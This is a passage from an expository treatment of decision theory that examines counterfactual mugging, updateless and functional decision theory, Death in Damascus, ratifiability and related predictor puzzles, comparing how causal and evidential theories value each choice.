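When the boxes are closed, the agent's act reveals only U. The payoff from a given disposition depends only on N, which is independent of U, so the values agree. Finding $1,000 reveals N, as seeing a full box can, and the values then differ. In the coin problem, seeing tails gives the agent as much information about the payoff from paying as any observation could, and the value of paying drops by $5,050. The value of refusing doesn't change, because refusing pays nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails.

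The methods can still lead to the same choice when their numbers differ, as they did for the agent who found $1,000. They rank two dispositions in opposite orders only if the observation changes which one has the higher expected payoff. This can take strong evidence. Suppose the agent glimpses the coin and thinks that it landed tails with probability t. Paying is then worth $10,000 − $10,100 × t, which is positive as long as t is below 100/101, or about 99%, so the twin network also favours paying below that threshold.

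An observation can also break a tie. In Mary's dice game, 2 and 4 were equally good bets before the roll, and her loss made 4 the better one. Mary doesn't have to decide which of these judgements to act on, because the game is over. In counterfactual mugging, the coin has already landed too, but the agent still has to decide whether to hand over the $100.

### Acting on the earlier probabilities

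*Updateless decision theory* tells her to act on the values from before the observation. It comes from Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai considers an agent that is a computer program S. It receives an input, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. The world is a larger program that runs S at some points. The agent asks how the larger program would run if S returned one output or another for this input, and picks the output that leads to the runs it likes best. In Nesov's problem, the larger program looks like this:

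```
balance = 100
if coin is "tails" and S("tails") is "pay":
    balance = balance - 100
if coin is "heads" and the predictor expects S("tails") to be "pay":
    balance = balance + 10,000
```

The agent cares about both runs of this program, one for each side of the coin, and gives each a weight of one half. If S("tails") is "pay", the final balance is $0 in the tails run and $10,100 in the heads run, for an average of $5,050. If it is "refuse", both balances are $100. An ordinary agent who receives the input "tails" sets the probability of the heads run to zero. Dai's agent doesn't, because it ignores a run only if its output makes no difference there, and its output affects the heads run through the prediction.

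This agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, it must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn is red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The urn starts with five red and five white balls. After one red ball is drawn, the best output is 4/9, as with Bayesian updating, because the agent receives that input only in runs that begin with a red ball. Leaving out the update makes no difference here, but it changes the decision when an output for one input has effects in runs where the agent receives a different input or none.

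McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the theory for whole policies. Before using any input, the agent finds the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility. When an input arrives, the agent gives the output that the mapping assigns to it. The sum it maximises has the same form as the one in Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* calls the nearest academic relative of these ideas. Dai leaves a large gap in how the probabilities in this sum are set. The agent has to judge how the predictor's forecast would vary with its own output, and Dai assigns this to a "mathematical intuition" whose workings he treats as an open problem.

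### For and against paying

One argument for paying starts from the case where the coin landed heads. If the predictor told you that you would have received $10,000 had you been willing to pay on tails, you would wish you had been that sort of person. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* concludes that if you want to be someone who does X in situation Y, you had better do X when Y arrives. The wish is reasonable for someone who has seen heads, but the person who must pay has seen tails and has no corresponding wish.

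Another commenter, who works on decision systems that can modify themselves, argues that a system that refuses to pay in such situations will rewrite itself into one that pays, so there is little point in studying systems that refuse. This is true of a system that foresees the deal, but a system that first hears of it after the coin lands tails, as Nesov's agent does, gains nothing by rewriting itself. Similarly, a CDT program rewrites itself before a predictor scans it but does nothing about scans that have already happened.

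A stronger argument uses a version of the problem in which the coin no longer matters. In the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, which two readers of Nesov's post devised independently, the predictor asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
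| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

After heads, the twin network ranks "pay on tails only" first, and after tails it ranks "pay on heads only" first. Both policies mean refusing now. An agent who always follows these rankings therefore refuses on both sides and gets nothing, while one who always pays is $9,900 better off however the coin lands. In Nesov's problem, a defender of refusing can say that the payer gains only on average, counting a world that didn't happen. That defense isn't available here, because the payer gains in the actual world.

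The inference from the symmetrical version back to Nesov's problem is doubtful, however. In the symmetrical version, if an agent knows that she would treat heads and tails alike, paying gives her evidence that the reward is coming. A follower of EDT can therefore pay for the same reason that she takes one box. Charging $200 on tails would make the two decisions less alike and weaken the evidence, but she could still hope for a reward, whereas Nesov's agent knows that she will get nothing.

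Knowing how the coin landed is the main reason to refuse. Several commenters on Nesov's post argue that the earlier self who would have agreed didn't know the result, and that a rational person uses what she has learned. One adds that the predictor rewards a *pre*commitment but is asking for a commitment, a different act with different consequences.

The argument from wealth supports paying less strongly than it supported one-boxing. If the predictor tossed a separate coin for each of a thousand payers, about 500 would lose $100 and about 500 would gain $10,000, so payers as a group would be far richer than refusers. If it tosses one coin for everybody and the coin lands tails, every payer loses $100 and refusers lose nothing. With Nesov's deterministic coin, no other result was ever possible, so a defender of paying can't point to any payer who got rich. She has to say that it is worth giving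 up $100 for a gain in a world that was possible only from an earlier point of view.

The loss can also be much worse than $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* adapts a case by the philosopher William MacAskill in which you must take one of two boxes. You can see a live bomb in the left box, and the right box will cover your living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. If you had committed before the prediction to taking the left box even if you saw a bomb, you would almost certainly have avoided the cleaning, at a minute risk of death. Someone who accepted that trade and still acts on the earlier probabilities takes the left box and burns to death.

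The post accepts this result. It suggests that the result is better understood as loyalty to one's past self, and that people find it absurd because they take it for a claim about which choice is rational. Everyone has reason to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and a person who has made this general commitment keeps it, even when the consequences are terrible. This makes the behaviour easier to understand, since people do keep resolutions they later regret. But it gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to pay. It also relies on the phrase "good to have committed to", which has no definite meaning until one specifies what the person making the commitment is assumed to know.

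### How early is the imagined commitment?

The follow-up post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probability of one half comes from. It belongs to somebody who has heard about the deal and the fair coin, but not the result. Nesov's agent was never in that position. Before the predictor spoke, she knew nothing of the deal, and afterwards she knew about both the deal and tails. To get $4,950, she has to keep one thing that the predictor told her and set aside another, and so take up a point of view that she never had. Other points of view give other values:

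| What the imagined earlier self knows | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The deal and the result | −$100 | $0 |
| The deal and the fair coin, but not the result | $4,950 | $0 |
| The deal and the full physical state before a deterministic toss | −$100 | $0 |
| Neither the deal nor the result | $4,950 × r | $10,000 × n |

A commenter on Nesov's post encountered the case in the third row. He proposed taking any action to which his past self would have committed "given perfect knowledge", then noticed that perfect knowledge would include how the coin would land. He remained sure that paying was right, but couldn't say which worlds the agent should average over. Another commenter added that the predictor must not use advance knowledge of the coin to decide whether to offer the deal. If it offers the deal only when it knows that the coin will land tails, one half is the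 wrong probability even for someone who hasn't heard the result.

In the last row, r is the earlier self's probability of meeting Nesov's predictor, and n is her probability of meeting No-mega, an opposite predictor invented by a reader. No-mega asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. From the earlier self's point of view, paying is the better policy only if n is less than 0.495 × r, meaning that she thinks she is less than about half as likely to meet No-mega as Nesov's predictor.

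One reply is that No-mega is irrelevant once you have met Nesov's predictor. But this means updating on an observation, which you are supposed not to do when you see tails. A better reply is that No-mega was much less likely than Nesov's predictor even before you met either. This needs some justification, and a person who has never met either has little evidence for it.

For a computer program, the natural place to stop is the moment it was written. A commenter on Dai's post suggests that a program should return whatever its creator would have chosen for that input when writing it. A creator who didn't yet know the result would have chosen to pay. By the same reasoning, as another commenter notes under *Counterfactual Mugging*, an agent built for a world where the coin has already landed tails has no reason to pay. Two programs with the same knowledge and goals could therefore be right to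 answer the same request differently, if one was written before the coin toss and the other after.

People have no set date from which to plan. Josh von Korff, a physics student whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007, proposed planning all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as calculated now, and sticking to the plan. Someone who adopts this rule before the toss will pay, provided her plan covers such deals. If she adopts it only after hearing "tails", she will plan to refuse. Meacham's answer is to use the beliefs one ought to have with no evidence at all. Her decision then doesn't depend on when she adopts the rule, but she has to know how likely each kind of predictor is before she has any experience of the world.

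It is also unclear whether having "no evidence" means having no mathematical knowledge. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and asks for the $100 because that digit is odd. An earlier self who could calculate the digit would not have assigned a probability of one half to its being even. To justify paying, the agent must imagine a self who doesn't know the digit but knows enough arithmetic to work out that the deal is worth $4,950.

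## Death in Damascus, where every choice is regretted

A gambler in the greedy casino can switch away from the machine she is drawn to and stop there. In Death in Damascus, the predictor anticipates the agent's final choice, so if she decides to switch, she then has the same reason to switch back.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, brought the story into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. The man knows that Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book names the city he is in. Armendt (2019), in *Causal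 Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes the passage and dates the oldest versions of the tale to the ninth century or earlier.

Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, value survival at $1,000 and charge $1 for the journey to Aleppo. Their Death never errs. In the model below he errs 1% of the time, like the predictor in the shared model:

```
U = "stay" with probability q, otherwise "flee"
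N = "error" with probability 0.01, otherwise "correct"

D = U
A = D
P = the city D leads to if N is "correct", the other city if N is "error"
V = (1,000 if the agent is not in city P, otherwise 0) - (1 if A is "flee", otherwise 0)
```

Suppose the agent in fact stays. Abduction fixes U at "stay", so Death is in Damascus with probability 0.99. Staying is then worth 0.01 × $1,000 = $10, and fleeing would have been worth 0.99 × $1,000 − $1 = $989. If she in fact flees, Death is probably in Aleppo, and the advice reverses:

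| What she in fact does | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | $10 | $989 |
| Flees to Aleppo | $990 | $9 |

Choosing either option gives the agent a reason to prefer the other. With the closed boxes, two-boxing came out $1,000 ahead whatever weights the agent gave the two rows. Here the better choice depends on the weights. Staying is worth $990 − $980 × q and fleeing is worth $9 + $980 × q, so staying is better if q is below about 50.05% and fleeing is better if q is above that.

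Precommitment avoids this problem if Death's book takes account of the commitment. Binding herself to Damascus is then worth $10 and binding herself to Aleppo is worth $9, so she should stay and save the fare. EDT gives the same two figures, and so does a twin network that replaces the disposition. She has reason to regret her choice only when she imagines changing the act while Death stays where he is. A commitment made after the book is written can't move Death either, so the payoffs in the table apply again.

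Her deliberation is circular, but the causal model isn't, because its lines run in order and give one result for each setting of U and N. In the story, Death tells her only the day. If he also told her which city the book named, she would go to the other one, and the equations would be circular, as they were with the transparent boxes.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the agent can choose her city by tossing a fair coin. If Death can't predict the toss, she escapes half the time, whichever city he waits in, and pays the fare half the time. The toss is worth $500 − $0.50 = $499.50, far more than choosing either city outright. An agent who can commit before the prediction should commit to the coin, provided the problem allows a coin that Death can't predict.

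| How Death deals with the coin | Value of tossing it |
|---|---|
| He can't foresee how it lands | $499.50 |
| He foresees how it lands, with 99% accuracy | $9.50 |
| He puts the book aside and finds anyone who randomises | −$0.50 |

The first row comes from Arif Ahmed, who added a merchant selling a truly random coin. Levinstein and Soares assume the second row for the ordinary story, arguing that Death would not be a reliable enough predictor if an agent could escape by tossing a coin in her head. The third row is Paul Weirich's version, which closes the same loophole as Nozick's rule that the opaque box stays empty for people who choose at random. Armendt warns that adding an option may only solve a different decision problem.

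In Ahmed's version, the book already exists when the merchant arrives, and it takes account of whether the agent will buy the coin but not of how the coin will land. CDT advises her not to pay for it. Whatever she believes about where Death is, the values of staying and fleeing add up to $999 and the coin is worth half of that, so one of those two options is always worth at least as much as a free coin, and more than a coin she has to pay for. A follower of EDT, or someone choosing a commitment before the prediction, would pay up to $489.50. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even firm defenders of CDT would refuse to buy the coin. This is a stronger complaint than the one about the $1 fare, since the coin raises her chance of survival from 1% to 50%.

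### Choices that survive their own discovery

Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent assumes she has decided on it. In the table, an act is ratifiable if it has the highest value in its own row. With the closed boxes, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, while in Death in Damascus neither act is ratifiable.

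William Harper answered that a mixture of the two can be ratifiable. If the journey is free, an even chance of each city is ratifiable, because an agent who has settled on it thinks Death equally likely to be in either place and has nothing to gain by changing her mind. Levinstein and Soares calculate that with a $1 fare, the mixture must give Damascus a 50.05% chance. But if Death can foresee the result of the random choice, a ratifiable mixture still brings the agent only about $9.50. Schwarz objects more fundamentally that decision theory should supply instructions for building an ideal agent, and that these should cover cases where no option is ratifiable.

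Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation offers a way to continue. As in his treatment of Newcomb's problem, the agent becomes more confident of an act when it looks better than the alternative. Now her beliefs about Death's location change along with her beliefs about herself:

| Her probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $108 | $891 |
| 70% | $304 | $695 |
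| 50.05% | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 30% | $696 | $303 |

An agent who starts out 90% sure that she will stay sees that fleeing is better and becomes less sure. One who starts at 30% becomes more sure. If they revise their beliefs smoothly, both settle at 50.05%, where staying and fleeing look equally good and neither agent has a reason to think further. Armendt notes that an agent who revises in jumps may swing back and forth past that point, but she too will settle if the jumps shrink in a suitable way.

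Causalists disagree about why an agent should reach this equilibrium and what she does once there. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. He therefore requires an ideally rational agent to be at the equilibrium whenever she decides, and he treats acting from that state of belief as performing the corresponding mixture. James Joyce argues that an agent should use all the free information she can get before she acts. In this problem, each round of deliberation supplies more until she reaches the equilibrium, where the two cities tie. Joyce holds that she may then pick either one.

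Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement. CDT ranks acts by an agent's current beliefs, so the ranking changes if those beliefs change. An agent interrupted at 70% should flee, and one who reaches 50.05% should break the tie however she likes. Deliberation also takes time, which may be worth more than the extra information. He advises anyone who recognises the pattern to just pick, and accepts that she can foresee regretting her choice.

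In an example from Schwarz, Death is now right only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill the agent if the agent ends up unsure of what she will do. With the same payoffs, being firmly resolved to stay is worth $400 and being firmly resolved to flee is worth $399, while deliberating to the equilibrium is fatal. The agent should firmly resolve on one of the cities, although neither choice is ratifiable.

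Even without the sister, the equilibrium figures are odd. The agent values each city at $499.50, as if she had an even chance of escape, although she knows that she will die with probability 0.99 whichever she picks. A causalist can answer that the figures are used to compare what the two acts would bring about, not to predict how well she will do. That is a fair answer when she only has to break a tie between two cities, but it is less satisfying when the same figures are her reason for refusing the merchant's coin.

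### Gallow's revision and the three boxes

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, calls a decision between two options *self-undermining* if each would look worse than the other once chosen. He takes such decisions as a reason to doubt orthodox CDT, and he has a causal theory of his own that doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. For each act, it asks how much better that act would be than its rival, given that she has chosen it. In Damascus the answers are

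staying: $10 − $989 = −$979

fleeing: $9 − $990 = −$981

Both choices are bad news, but staying is slightly less bad, so the rule recommends staying, as precommitment does. In Newcomb's problem with closed boxes, the same calculation gives +$1,000 for two-boxing and −$1,000 for one-boxing, so the rule recommends two-boxing and no longer agrees with precommitment.

An agent who follows the rule also buys Ahmed's coin. Suppose Death is equally likely to wait in either city when he expects a toss. An agent who tosses a free coin then does $0.50 worse than if she had stayed, while an agent who stays does $489.50 worse than if she had tossed. By this measure, she should pay up to $244.50 for the coin. Refusing the coin is therefore a fault of orthodox CDT, not of every theory that holds the prediction fixed.

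Gallow's main example has a different kind of circle. A predictor with 80% accuracy has prepared three boxes, A, B and C, and the agent may take one. When the predictor is wrong, its two possible mistakes are equally likely. The contents depend on what it expected, with a loss standing for a bill that she must pay:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
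| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

If C is unavailable, CDT values B at $70 more than A, however likely the agent thinks she is to take either. Similarly, it prefers C to B if A is unavailable, and A to C if B is unavailable. These preferences form a cycle. Each holds whatever she expects to choose, whereas in Damascus her preference between two cities depends on how likely she thinks she is to go to each.

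An assistant can exploit this. The agent names a box, say A, and the assistant then takes C off the menu and offers to switch her to B for $60. By CDT's reckoning she gains $70, so she pays, and she would have paid to switch whichever box she had named. The boxes bring her nothing on average, so she loses $60 on average. She could have had B for free by naming it first and refusing to switch. Causalists usually explain why two-boxers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor put less money in front of them. That defense fails here because someone who refused to switch would have had the same boxes.

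Gallow still defends the individual preferences. Adding C to a choice between A and B gives the agent a new reason to favour A, since she prefers A to C and C to B. C is therefore relevant to the choice between A and B, and CDT need not rank A and B the same way when C is available as when it isn't. In Gallow's own theory, the agent is indifferent among the three boxes.

He accepts that she loses $60 and blames this on her inability to bind her later self. He compares her to a village whose members each act rationally but together ruin their common pasture. Her earlier and later selves count as separate agents, as in Schwarz's reply to the Newcomb Insurance puzzle. A person who could commit to refusing the assistant's offer would keep her money, but Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle applies here too.

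### Levinstein and Soares's case for FDT

An agent following FDT stays in Damascus. It reasons that if its decision function returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo too, so fleeing would only add the fare. It buys the random coin for the same reason. Levinstein and Soares grant that an agent following some unorthodox version of CDT might also buy the coin, so they add a case meant to defeat every standard version of CDT.

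In Death on Olympus, Death is again infallible, the journey to Aleppo is free, and the agent can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

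Climbing does worse than going to either city, wherever Death is, so CDT rules it out. A CDT agent therefore goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. An FDT agent climbs, meets Death at the top and gets $500. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't help the CDT agent, because climbing is dominated whatever she believes she will do.

EDT also climbs, stays in Damascus and buys the coin. Levinstein and Soares reject it because of a case they call XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor that knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter, which says it was sent because exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that her house has no termites, so EDT pays.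 CDT and FDT refuse, since paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. She would also do better to precommit to refusing, because a policy of paying costs her $1,000 when there are no termites and saves her nothing when there are, since she then gets no letter but still has the termites.

The causalist has a good reply about Olympus. If the CDT agent meets Death in Aleppo, climbing would have saved her life but left her $1 worse off by her own valuation. The $500 was available only to people whom Death expected on the mountain, just as the million is available only to people whom the predictor expects to one-box. Levinstein and Soares say that opinion on Newcomb's problem is too divided to settle anything, and they offer their new cases as clearer evidence. But Olympus has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with a dominated act that the predictor rewards in advance, so it gives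 a convinced two-boxer no new reason to change her mind. The coin is a harder case for her because neither staying nor fleeing dominates it.

Levinstein and Soares make a similar reply themselves when they discuss Murder Lesion, a case that Andy Egan devised against CDT. An agent wonders whether to shoot a despot. In their version, 20% of people have a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, as do one in ten of the rest, so two thirds of shooters miss, and shooters' average payoff is about −16.7. A CDT agent who deliberates to equilibrium is indifferent and sometimes shoots.

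FDT's advice depends on how the lesion works, since no lesion can change what a fixed function returns. In the version that Levinstein and Soares describe, the lesion sometimes overrides the function and otherwise leaves it in control. When the function is in control, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that people who shoot may fare worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control.

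Two-boxers explain their own smaller winnings in the same way. Levinstein and Soares can appeal to FDT's distinction between predictions and lesions, but a causalist will answer that an appointment book written weeks ago is as far beyond her control as a lesion.
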